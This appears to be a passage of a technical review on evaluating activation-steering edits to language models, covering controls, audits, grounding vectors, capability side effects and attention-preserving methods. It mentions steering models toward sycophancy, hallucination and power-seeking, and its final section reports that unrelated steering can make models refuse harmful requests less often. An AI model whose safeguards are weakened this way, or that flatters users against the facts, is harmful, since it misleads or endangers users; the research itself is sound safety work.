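The easiest test is to fix every setting and run the edit on new questions, which rules out gains that come only from picking the best of many settings. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for contrastive activation addition in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, covering seven behaviours that included hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). Each question offered two options, and the score was the probability the model gave to the one showing the behaviour. Over 109 settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the new ones.

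Raj's new questions came from the same datasets as the old ones, but *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used a different source. It audited a vector meant to keep a model truthful when the user believes something false, using 1,024 questions built from FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking. The edit shifted scores toward the right option in Qwen3-14B and away from it in Gemma-3-27B, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not pass either. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models.

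A good prompt is a baseline of another kind. It shows whether the edit is worth making, though not why the edit works. In the largest such comparison, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make Gemma-2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary instructions. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two models. A language model rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept ($a$), relevance to the instruction ($b$) and fluency ($c$), and the final score was the harmonic mean

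$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c}$$

The combined score is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent reply that ignores the instruction scores zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Only one steering method, which trains its vector to produce the concept, was competitive with them. Difference in means was among the best methods at detecting a concept but not at steering toward it, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. SAEs did poorly at both. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the result for SAEs. With a supervised method for selecting and labelling features, their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, on the same benchmark.

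AxBench favours prompting to some extent, because it is easy to prompt a model to mention a bridge. Getting a model to follow a false passage is harder, and the opinion prompt sometimes did worse than ContextFocus on that task. Anyone who proposes a grounding edit should still compare it with the best prompt they can write, because a plain instruction is a weak baseline.

### Random vectors and shuffled labels

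One can check whether any edit of the same size would have worked by replacing the vector with a random one of equal length and keeping the layer, tokens and multiplier the same. Li and colleagues did this on TruthfulQA, and the random direction had almost no effect.

Random vectors are a weak control because they are nearly perpendicular to the vector being tested, and later layers may largely ignore them. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Luo and colleagues measured a spread of 0.014 around zero in Qwen3-14B, as expected for about 5,000 dimensions.

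A vector from shuffled labels is more demanding. For each contrast pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the positive activation minus the negative one. The researcher tosses a coin for each pair, swaps its two labels if the coin lands tails, and averages as before:

$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

This control vector is computed from the same examples by the same procedure as the real one, but without consistent labels, and is then rescaled to the same length. If the real vector does better, its effect isn't due only to the kind of text in the examples.

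However, shuffling removes every consistent difference between the two sides, including unwanted ones. In the pairs that Anand and colleagues used, only the positive prompt has a passage. Shuffling puts about half the passages on each side, so the signal that a passage is present mostly cancels along with any signal for relying on it. A vector that encodes only the presence of a passage would easily outperform its shuffled versions, so the control can't show that a contrast isolates grounding.

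### Equal disturbance on unrelated prompts

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. One can instead match how much each vector changes the model's predictions on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ gives the next-token probabilities without the edit and $q$ gives them with it, then

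$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{\text{tokens } t} p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero if the edit changes nothing. If the model was evenly split between two tokens and the edit makes the split 71 to 29, the divergence is about 0.10.

Luo and colleagues adjusted the multiplier of every vector, real or random, until the average divergence on a set of neutral prompts lay between 0.09 and 0.11. They did this without looking at any behaviour score, so the search couldn't favour the real vector. For small edits with multiplier $c$,

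$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. A random vector that the model barely responds to has a small $v^\top F v$, and so gets a larger $c$. The comparison then shows how much each vector changes the behaviour for the same amount of general disruption. The match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts, and the same edit may disturb the test prompts more or less.

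### Two audits that seem to disagree

Raj found that random and shuffled vectors had almost no effect on average, even at matched KL (a control taken from SteerCheck). Luo and colleagues found that random vectors at matched KL produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect, and the real vector failed their full test in Qwen3-14B. Both audits used contrastive activation addition, so the difference between their results matters when choosing controls, although neither tested a vector for context grounding.

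The table compares the results. Raj drew 20 vectors of each kind per setting, and the third column gives the share of settings, pooled across the four models, where the real vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile. Luo and colleagues drew 320 of each kind for one behaviour at one layer. Their score is the change in the logit gap between the two options.

| Control | Raj: average gain (real vector: 0.124) | Raj: real vector beats 97.5th percentile | Luo and colleagues: 95th percentile of effect (real vector: 4.23) |
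|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% | – |
| Random, matched KL | 0.003 | 84% | 2.35 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation, matched KL | – | – | 3.84 |
| Shuffled labels, equal length | 0.001 | 72% | – |
| Shuffled labels, matched KL | – | – | 4.12 |

The audits disagree partly because they count gains differently. In SteerCheck, random vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so the average would be zero if reversing a vector simply reversed its effect. So disturbing this model tends to raise this score, whatever the direction. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and counted movement in the intended direction as a gain. A general upward drift of 0.03 would count as +0.03 when steering up and −0.03 when steering down, so it would mostly cancel out. Raj's near-zero averages therefore don't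 rule out the drift that Luo and colleagues found.

The real vector changed the score by +4.23, and its exact opposite changed it by −3.90. Half the sum of these, 0.17, is the part of the change that doesn't depend on the sign. That is only 4% of the real vector's effect, so it would be wrong to attribute a quarter of the effect to drift.

For shuffled labels, the average tells us even less. About half of the shuffled vectors point partly toward the real one and half partly away from it, so their effects cancel even if each is large. The useful question is how often a shuffled vector does as well as the real one, and here the audits agree better. In Raj's data, the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of shuffled vectors in 72% of settings overall and in only 53% for Llama 3.1. (With 20 draws, that percentile lies between the two best, so it is a rough threshold.)

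In SteerCheck, 4 of the 320 shuffled vectors outperformed the real one, giving an adjusted p-value of 0.016. This was above the 0.01 threshold Luo and colleagues had set in advance, so the average effect failed the test. It would have passed if only two shuffled vectors had outperformed the real one.

The full test also has a stricter part, which the real vector failed against all three kinds of control. Luo and colleagues ranked the 128 test questions by how much the edit helped and looked at the seventh worst, where the score had fallen by 1.5, a loss that an average gain can hide. They warn that they don't know how sensitive this part of the test is, so the failure doesn't show that the vector lacks a specific effect.

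A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector meant to reduce toxic language passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. None of these results held in a check that slightly relaxed the shuffling's assumption that either label order in a pair is equally likely.

### Why shuffled vectors still resemble the real one

A quarter of the shuffled vectors in SteerCheck had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that beat it were above 0.80. One might expect random signs to cancel the shared direction, and they do shrink it. But they shrink everything else in the average by about the same factor, $1/\sqrt{n}$, and rescaling then restores the length. Luo and colleagues derive a simple estimate for the spread of the cosine. With $u$ for the real vector at length 1,

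$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(d_i\cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert^2}}$$

If each pair's difference has a component of length 0.6 along $u$ and a perpendicular component of length 0.8, then $A=0.6$ whether there are 100 pairs or 10,000. In the audited case, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't fix the problem, so anyone who reports a shuffled-label control should also report $A$ or the cosines. Computing either requires only the saved activations.

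Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 control vectors by their cosine similarity to the real vector. Those with a cosine near 0.30 had 73% of the real vector's effect, those near 0.49 had 85%, and those near 0.90 had 97%. In this case, a vector can differ greatly from the real one and still steer well, so a large effect is poor evidence that the direction is right. The grouping mixes three kinds of control and covers one behaviour in one model, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings.

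### Mirrored questions and unreliable judges

An edit can also raise the score by giving the model a simple habit that the test questions happen to reward. To test for this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user asserts a wrong answer and one in which the user asserts the right one. A truthfulness vector should improve the model's answers to the first and not worsen its answers to the second. With two models each scored in two ways, all four results improved when the user was wrong, but three got worse when the user was right, as would be expected if the vector simply made the model disagree with people.

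A knowledge-conflict test could easily include control questions whose passage agrees with the model's memory. An edit that only made the model contradict its memory would make it give the passage's answer more often when the passage conflicts with its memory and less often when the two agree.

Three human raters judged freely written answers and found that the edit made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen3-14B gained less than 2 points. On the automatic scores, however, Qwen had the only result of the four that showed no loss when the user was right. A developer choosing between the two models could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they used.

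Luo and colleagues wanted a language model to rate the answers from all the control vectors, because there were too many for people to rate. They first required its ratings to agree with the human ratings at an average F1 score of at least 0.80. It scored 0.56 on average and zero in at least one category, so they treat all results based on its ratings as descriptive only. Many grounding results, including those on acknowledging hints, depend on similar language-model judges.

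On two-option questions, steering toward hallucination with Raj's vector increased it, and steering away reduced it. In open-ended answers, both directions raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. If both signs of a vector move a behaviour the same way, the vector is disturbing that behaviour rather than controlling it. Raj didn't check the judge that gave these scores against people either, so the open-ended result would be worth repeating with human raters.

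### A vector for a rival concept

None of the controls above can distinguish a concept from closely related ones. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) tests for this distinction by building a second vector in the same way for a competing concept. The two concepts were Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by its effect on welfare. Each vector was the difference between activations under an instruction to apply one framework and activations under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons.

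A language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both frameworks. Let $Y_K(v)$ be the Kantian score under vector $v$. The specificity of the Kantian vector $v_K$, compared with the utilitarian vector $v_U$, is

$$\mathrm{Spec}(K) = Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)$$

and the test averages this with the matching figure for the utilitarian vector. If both vectors make the model reason more about ethics in general, that effect cancels. Xu and Sun set the smallest useful difference at 1/12 before running the test.

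Instructions passed easily. Telling the model to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. But the vectors changed both scores in similar ways. In the main experiment, all six combinations of strength and construction method fell below 1/12 in every model. At the lower strength, between a fifth and more than half of the vector pairs produced word-for-word identical answers, a result that doesn't depend on a judge.

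The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a specific part:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity $c$, the specific part $d$ makes up $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. Here it made up only 5–8%, and the rest resembled a generic request to apply some ethical framework. To check the method, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have much less in common. At twice their natural length, the tone vectors passed the test in all three models.

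The experiment is small, with 8 situations in the main test and 24 more for the most important setting. A second judge classified the vectors the same way, although the two judges agreed only weakly on the Kantian score.

Lou and colleagues compared vectors from contrast pairs with conflicting, aligned and irrelevant passages, which is close to a rival test for grounding. The vectors were so similar that the part specific to each was only 5–6% of its squared length, as with the ethical frameworks. The vector from conflicting passages still performed best in every comparison, so a small specific part can matter.

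A stricter control for a vector like ContextFocus would be a second vector built from the same passages and questions, but with the instruction to answer from memory and ignore the passage. For both vectors, the researcher would subtract the activations from the same neutral prompt, which contains the passage but no instruction about sources. If both vectors raised the context-answer rate, the effect would come from being told which source to use rather than from being told to use the passage.

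### Exchanging natural activation values

A vector can pass all the tests so far even if the model never uses it on its own. To check whether it does, researchers can swap naturally occurring activations between prompts instead of adding an artificial vector. Shih and colleagues did this with claims about colours. They paired prompts that presented a claim as definite, such as that the grass is purple, with prompts that called the same claim an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim in 90% of the definite prompts and 14% of the rumour prompts.

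The researchers learned the authority direction from prompts in which the claim was true, so the direction couldn't simply encode a conflict. For each pair of false claims, they then measured the component along that direction, $z = s\cdot h$, where $s$ has length 1, and gave the rumour prompt the value from its confident twin:

$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

The subscripts $H$ and $L$ mark high and low authority. The swap leaves everything perpendicular to $s$ unchanged. The researchers also made the reverse swap, and repeated each swap at eight layers during the same run.

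The swaps closed 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. These percentages are easy to misread, because the formula adds the effects of the two swaps:

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L\leftarrow H}-p_L)+(p_H-p_{H\leftarrow L})}{p_H-p_L}$$

Here $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the rates of following the claim before the swap, and $p_{L\leftarrow H}$ is the rate for low-authority prompts with the high-authority value. If both swaps worked perfectly, the result would be 200%. On average, each swap closed about a third of the gap between $p_H$ and $p_L$ in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The paper also gives the halved figure, as a "mediation index", but its abstract uses the larger one.

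The strength of the evidence also varies by model. In Qwen, swapping along the authority direction had at least seven times the effect of the strongest control. In Llama, it had only 1.2 times the effect of swapping along random combinations of the stream's natural directions of variation. In OLMo, the difference from this control was marginal.

Swapping values along more directions increased the effect but weakened the evidence that authority was responsible for it. In a separate Qwen test, using two directions per layer instead of one raised the mediation index from 0.33 to 0.69, but directions learned from shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 draws.

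Even so, the Qwen result for the single direction is better evidence than a steering gain, because it shows that ordinary variation along the direction affects which source the model follows. Steering the same model at a single layer raised the rate of following the claim from 14% to 76%, but only by adding four times the average natural difference.

Directions learned on colours transferred poorly to a second task, about what objects are made of. They closed 9% of the gap there, compared with 57% for directions learned on the task itself (or about 4% and 29% per swap). The best control closed 4%, so little of the colour directions' effect was specific to authority. The authority values transferred better than the directions. Values measured on colour prompts closed 68% of the gap when the researchers inserted them along the directions for materials. Average values did as well as values from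 individual prompts, so little more than "high" or "low" seems to transfer.

Researchers usually learn grounding vectors on one dataset and use them on others. If a vector fails on a new task, learning a new direction on that task with the same method may be enough.

On the state and country questions, a probe could read authority almost perfectly, but swapping the direction at any one of the 28 layers barely changed the model's choices. Accurate probing therefore doesn't show that a direction affects those choices. Shih and colleagues tried only single-layer swaps there, so the model may still use the direction on these questions. They report that on the colour task, single-layer swaps also had smaller effects than the eight-layer swap that worked. Repeating the eight-layer swap on states and countries would show whether the model doesn't use the direction there or the single-layer swaps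 changed too few layers.

### Whether later computation uses the edited state

An edit could change what the model computes from, or it could only push the final answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a puzzle to distinguish the two. A series of moves changes a state, and one bit of that state depends on the order of the moves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move, then edited the residual stream at the written bit to encode the opposite value, leaving the text unchanged.

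If the model computes from the edited state, its next bit should be the result of applying the next move to that state. This happened 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, which couldn't happen if the edit only favoured one particular answer.

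They then tried ordinary steering with function vectors. A function vector is the average output of chosen attention heads over prompts that show a task correctly, such as translating English words into Spanish. They added this vector to prompts with scrambled examples. If the vector recreates the state the model is in when it does the task, then copying in the real activation from a correct prompt should also work. So should adding a vector no longer than the natural difference between the activations on the two prompts.

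Neither worked. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of copying the real activations at the chosen layer and all later layers.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation from a correct prompt | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Function vector at full length | 54 | 82 |

The full-length vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Llama, other vectors of that length had little effect or the opposite effect. In Qwen, three other structured vectors, including one for a different task, worked slightly better than the right one. The researchers tested one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it, so it's unclear how common this is.

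Grounding papers could easily report the same ratio. ContextFocus adds twice the average difference between its two kinds of prompt, which is much closer to a natural change, although that difference includes the effect of the whole passage and instruction. Inference-time intervention shifts the output of each chosen attention head by 15 standard deviations, so its success is weak evidence about how the unedited model handles truth.

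One way to test an edit for context grounding is to change the answer in the passage while keeping the edit the same. If the edit makes the model rely on the passage, the output should follow the new answer. In the authority study's version of this check, steering raised the score of the claimed colour more than that of any of the other eleven colours in 76% of prompts, so the vector wasn't just raising the score of purple whatever colour was claimed.

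### Accurate representations that did not correct errors

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use what a model represents internally to fix its mistakes. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. In its replies, the model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning a randomly chosen hazard scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless case 98% of the time.

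Steering corrected only a minority of the model's missed hazards. The steering vector was the average activation for hazards the model had caught minus the average for those it had missed. At strength 1, it corrected 5 of the 79 misses and made 5 of the 65 correct replies wrong, while a random direction corrected 7 misses. At strength 10, it corrected 19 misses and made 4 correct replies wrong, but this improvement can be attributed to the vector only if a random direction at strength 10 does worse. Setting SAE features to their average values on caught hazards changed no verdicts.

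Basu and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion that this kind of steering may have fundamental limits. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished doctor-written cases from patient messages would reach an AUROC of about 0.83, so the probe may be worse at detecting hazards than its score suggests. The steering vector also had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases.

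The SAE result is suspicious as well. The researchers trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens and replaced the stream with the SAE's reconstruction. That replacement alone should have changed some replies, yet no verdict changed in any of the three conditions, including the one with random features. The edit may not have reached the output, or the keyword matching used to classify replies may have missed its effects. A fairer test would steer along the hazard direction, use cases from a single source, and compare the results with those from a random vector at every strength.

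## Side effects on fluency, ability and refusals

A grounding edit that works for the right reason can still do harm, because it also acts on prompts that needed no correction. Lou and colleagues measured this harm for their own vectors. They took questions that the model had answered correctly from memory, left out the conflicting passage, and applied the vector toward context or toward memory at strengths they had already chosen. Since the model had answered all of these questions correctly, a harmless edit would have left accuracy at 100%.

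The third column of the table shows the results. The last column comes from a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B with the conflicting passage present. It gives the number of outputs the paper counts as valid, as a percentage of the number without steering.

| Dataset | Steered toward | Accuracy without conflict (%) | Valid outputs with conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | Memory | 98.0 | 98.6 |
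| ParaConflict | Context | 85.5 | 75.5 |
| MacNoise | Memory | 80.8 | 71.5 |
| MacNoise | Context | 86.7 | 67.4 |
| MemoTrap | Memory | 84.2 | 74.5 |
| MemoTrap | Context | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| CounterFact | Memory | 88.8 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | Context | 91.7 | 92.8 |

Steering toward context had worse side effects than steering toward memory only on ParaConflict, although the paper says this was true of some datasets. On the other three, steering toward memory had worse side effects, even though it pushed the model toward the source it was already using.

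The construction of the vector suggests why. It is the average activation for bare questions minus the average for questions with a conflicting passage. Adding it at strength $\alpha$ to an average bare question gives

$$\bar h_{\text{bare}} + \alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{bare}} - \bar h_{\text{conflict}})$$

When a passage is present, the edit restores the state that the question produces on its own. A bare question is already in that state, so the edit pushes it further by $\alpha$ times the whole gap between the states with and without a passage. The strengths chosen for Llama-3.1-8B were 1.6 to 3.0, so the edited state is probably one that no ordinary prompt produces. Steering a bare question toward context causes a different problem because it adds the signal of a passage that doesn't exist.

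Some of the accuracy loss may come from broken text rather than wrong facts. The three rows with more than 90% valid outputs also have the three highest accuracies. This comparison assumes that both columns describe the same model, but the paper doesn't specify which model the accuracy figures describe. In one of the paper's failure cases, steering toward a false passage made the model write that the *Titanic* sank "at the saint petersburg in the saint petersburg is not a ocean".

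The accuracy figures also leave out any benefit, because they cover only questions the model originally answered correctly. A test that also included the questions it originally got wrong would show the net effect.

Lou and colleagues' instruction-following results are more reassuring. When they reran ContextFocus on IFEval and FollowBench, the four models' scores changed by between −1.8 and +0.9 points, which is within the noise for about 500 prompts. But both tests require the model to use something in the prompt, which context-grounding vectors encourage, so the tests are unlikely to reveal harm to abilities that rely on memory.

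### Setting a limit on lost ability

The rest of the evidence comes from vectors built to change other behaviors, such as refusal, sycophancy or power-seeking. It shows which side effects a grounding edit could have, but not how often they would occur.

Raj chose each edit under an explicit limit on lost ability. After picking a layer by behaviour alone, Raj tested strengths from −2 to 2 on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues). Let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$. A strength was allowed only if

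$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the allowed strengths, Raj took the one with the largest change in behaviour, then tested it on new questions for both behaviour and ability.

With a limit of 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no useful strength that met it. Of the other 24, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 edits passed both tests, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Raising the limit from 1 to 3 points therefore made far more edits usable, but raising it to 5 added few.

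The strictest limit may reject some harmless edits. Suppose an edit changes 5% of the answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. On 1,500 questions, the confidence interval would typically extend 1.1 points below zero, so the edit would fail a 1-point limit even though overall accuracy hasn't changed. The edit would need about 1,900 questions to have an even chance of passing. Raj acknowledges that this uncertainty could explain some of the failures. The selection rule also makes failures more likely, because the strongest allowed edit is often close to the limit and a small change on new questions can push it over.

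The 3-point limit also did not prevent losses on measures it didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell by an average of 10.2 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and by more with stronger edits. Each GSM8K test used only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 conditions, so the average is more informative than any single result.

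The gap probably arises because the three protected benchmarks supply the possible answers, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. The edit then acts at every step, and an early mistake can make the rest of the solution wrong. Multiple-choice tests also wouldn't reveal unfinished replies. In open-ended tests, Llama 3.1 failed to finish its reply within 4,096 tokens five times when Raj steered it toward hallucination and seven times when steered away from refusing.

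### Attention drawn away from the prompt

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced some of the lost ability to attention. (This is not the Luo who led *SteerCheck*.) They studied edits to attention queries, where the effect is easier to isolate than in the residual stream. A head scores each earlier token by comparing a query vector $q$ from the current position with that token's key vector $k_j$. Adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes token $j$'s score by

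$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. Since only differences between scores matter, attention shifts from one token to another whenever $r$ is more aligned with the second token's key. For example, suppose a few important tokens receive 80% of a head's attention. If the edit raises the scores of all the other tokens by 1, the important tokens' share falls to 60%.

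In the texts tested, which averaged about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention away from these "focus tokens", and stronger edits did so more. Under a vector for power-seeking, the model wrote that "the cost of the pizza is not provided" in a problem that gave the price, which is the kind of error a grounding edit is meant to prevent.

Blocking every shift in attention doesn't help, because query steering works only by shifting attention. When the researchers removed the main directions in which keys vary, most of the steering effect was gone by the time those directions accounted for 20% of the variance. Their method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), removes only the shifts from focus tokens to the rest:

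1. Run the model on a sample of ordinary tasks and find each head's focus tokens.
2. Subtract the keys of other tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and find the few directions that account for 90% of these differences, measured by squared length.
3. In the 20% of heads where $r$ would disturb the balance most, remove these directions from $r$.

If the columns of $U$ are the directions to remove, the new vector is $r' = r - UU^\top r$. This is the operation Revis uses to clean its visual vector, extended to several directions. Attention can still move among the focus tokens, which may be why the edit still works.

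The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The TruthfulQA column shows the intended gain from steering toward truthfulness. The other columns show ability scores, averaged over four steering tasks.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Instruction following | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
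| Inference-time intervention | 66.8 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all the gain of plain query steering and avoided most of its damage, although it still lost 8.6 points on GSM8K. In a separate test, the researchers split the vectors in the high-risk heads into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes. The kept part produced most of the steering effect, while the removed part caused most of the lost ability, which is good evidence that these shifts in attention cause the damage.

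The comparison with residual-stream steering is less fair. Contrastive activation addition lowered ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag scores to about 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. But Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength only for its effect on behaviour. Raj used the same kind of vector with a limit on lost ability, and most of those edits lowered scores on the same two benchmarks by no more than a few points. The table therefore shows the effect of steering without a limit on strength. A fairer ranking would compare the methods' behavioural gains at an equal loss of ability.

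Long prompts made the damage worse. The researchers hid short facts in long texts and asked the model to retrieve them, while steering it to put its replies in quotation marks. Without steering, retrieval accuracy was 97.8% at 16,000 tokens. With query steering, accuracy fell from 99.5% at 1,000 tokens to 72.6% at 16,000, and the share of replies in quotation marks fell from 88.5% to 36.4%. With SKOP, the model retrieved 88.2% of the facts at 16,000 tokens and put 71.6% of its replies in quotation marks. The test covers one model and one simple formatting task, but it matters for context grounding because users often give retrieval systems documents of this length.

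Luo and colleagues leave residual-stream edits to future work because such edits can change keys, values and MLP outputs as well as queries. The problem is simpler for the two main context-grounding methods, ContextFocus and the vector of Lou and colleagues, because they edit only the end of the prompt or the tokens after it. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so these edits leave the passage's keys and values unchanged at every layer. They can alter attention to the passage only by changing later queries or by drawing attention to the edited tokens instead. One could therefore directly measure how much attention the important parts of a passage lose under either edit. SKOP would need adapting, because a residual edit's effect on later queries varies with the prompt.

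### Overlapping directions and forecasts

Side effects also arise because directions for different behaviours overlap. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how well measuring this overlap identifies side effects. They defined 67 behaviours, from giving examples to refusing requests, and built vectors from prompts that express or suppress each one. In each of three models, about 50 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They applied these vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a language model rated every reply for all 67 behaviours.

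Each vector caused statistically significant changes in roughly 22 to 33 other behaviours, or 33% to 50% of the possible side effects. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions in a small control test. One pattern explained about 64% of the variation, ranging from longer, more explanatory replies to brief ones. Grounding edits may shift replies along the same axis, since ContextFocus halved answer length in Llama-3.1-8B. It would be sensible to check whether such an edit also removes explanations or warnings that users need.

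Raw cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained at most 23%. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, and cosine similarity can't predict this because it is the same in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other significantly, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign.

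A small example shows how two vectors can have no overlap and still interfere. Let $v_i$ be the vector for behaviour $i$ and $g_j$ the direction in which behaviour $j$ increases fastest. For a small edit, the effect of steering $i$ on $j$ is about $v_i\cdot g_j$. Take

$$v_1=(1,0),\quad g_1=(1,-1),\quad v_2=(0,1),\quad g_2=(1,1)$$

The two vectors are perpendicular, and each increases its own behaviour by 1. However, the first vector also increases the second behaviour by 1, and the second vector reduces the first behaviour by 1. These effects depend on how later layers respond to each vector, which can't be determined from the angle between them.

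Later layers can also respond nonlinearly, so that doubling an edit more than doubles a side effect. Ong and colleagues found only mild nonlinearity, but they had limited every vector to strengths at which the text stayed coherent. At higher strengths, behaviour can change abruptly, as it did when text generated with ContextFocus began to loop.

Raj also found that the similarity between vectors only weakly predicts their side effects. Across 1,176 measurements, vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to push other behaviours the same way, but the correlation was only 0.29, and the size of the similarity was almost unrelated to the size of the effect. Side effects were largest about 42% of the way through the network, averaging 0.036 compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths tested. In the three 32-layer models, most of the layers Raj chose for their strong effect on the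 target behaviour are at or near that depth. Moving an edit away from that depth to avoid side effects may therefore also weaken its intended effect.

Ong and colleagues tried to forecast side effects without steering the model at all. From ordinary replies, they learned a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the layer to be edited. They also trained a linear probe $r_j$ at the later layer to detect each behaviour. The forecast for steering behaviour $i$ is then

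$$\hat M_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

It requires at most about 2,000 ordinary replies per model, whereas measuring all the effects takes roughly 128,000 steered ones. A grounding vector could be substituted for $v_i$.

The forecasts had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Among the largest predicted effects, the forecasts got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 66% to 75% for cosine similarity, a difference that could be due to chance. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time.

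Forecasting was less useful for finding a new vector's largest effects than a list of the behaviours that had usually changed most under other vectors. Of the five behaviours the list ranked highest, 42% to 54% were among the most affected, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. The list did better because the behaviour being measured explained 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, while the vector applied explained 5% to 15%. This favours a standard set of tests over one designed around each vector.

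All these scores depend on a language-model judge. A second judge agreed closely with the first, but one researcher's ratings of replies met the target for agreement on only four of 15 behaviours. The broad pattern is more reliable than the result for any one behaviour.

### Refusals

Several papers report that steering for a purpose unrelated to safety can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Ong and colleagues cite four, including *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025; first titled *SteeringControl*), a framework for evaluating how steering affects safety. The vectors they describe were meant to produce harmless compliance or a style of output, not grounding. Lou and colleagues didn't test refusals, so the size of this risk for their vector is unknown.

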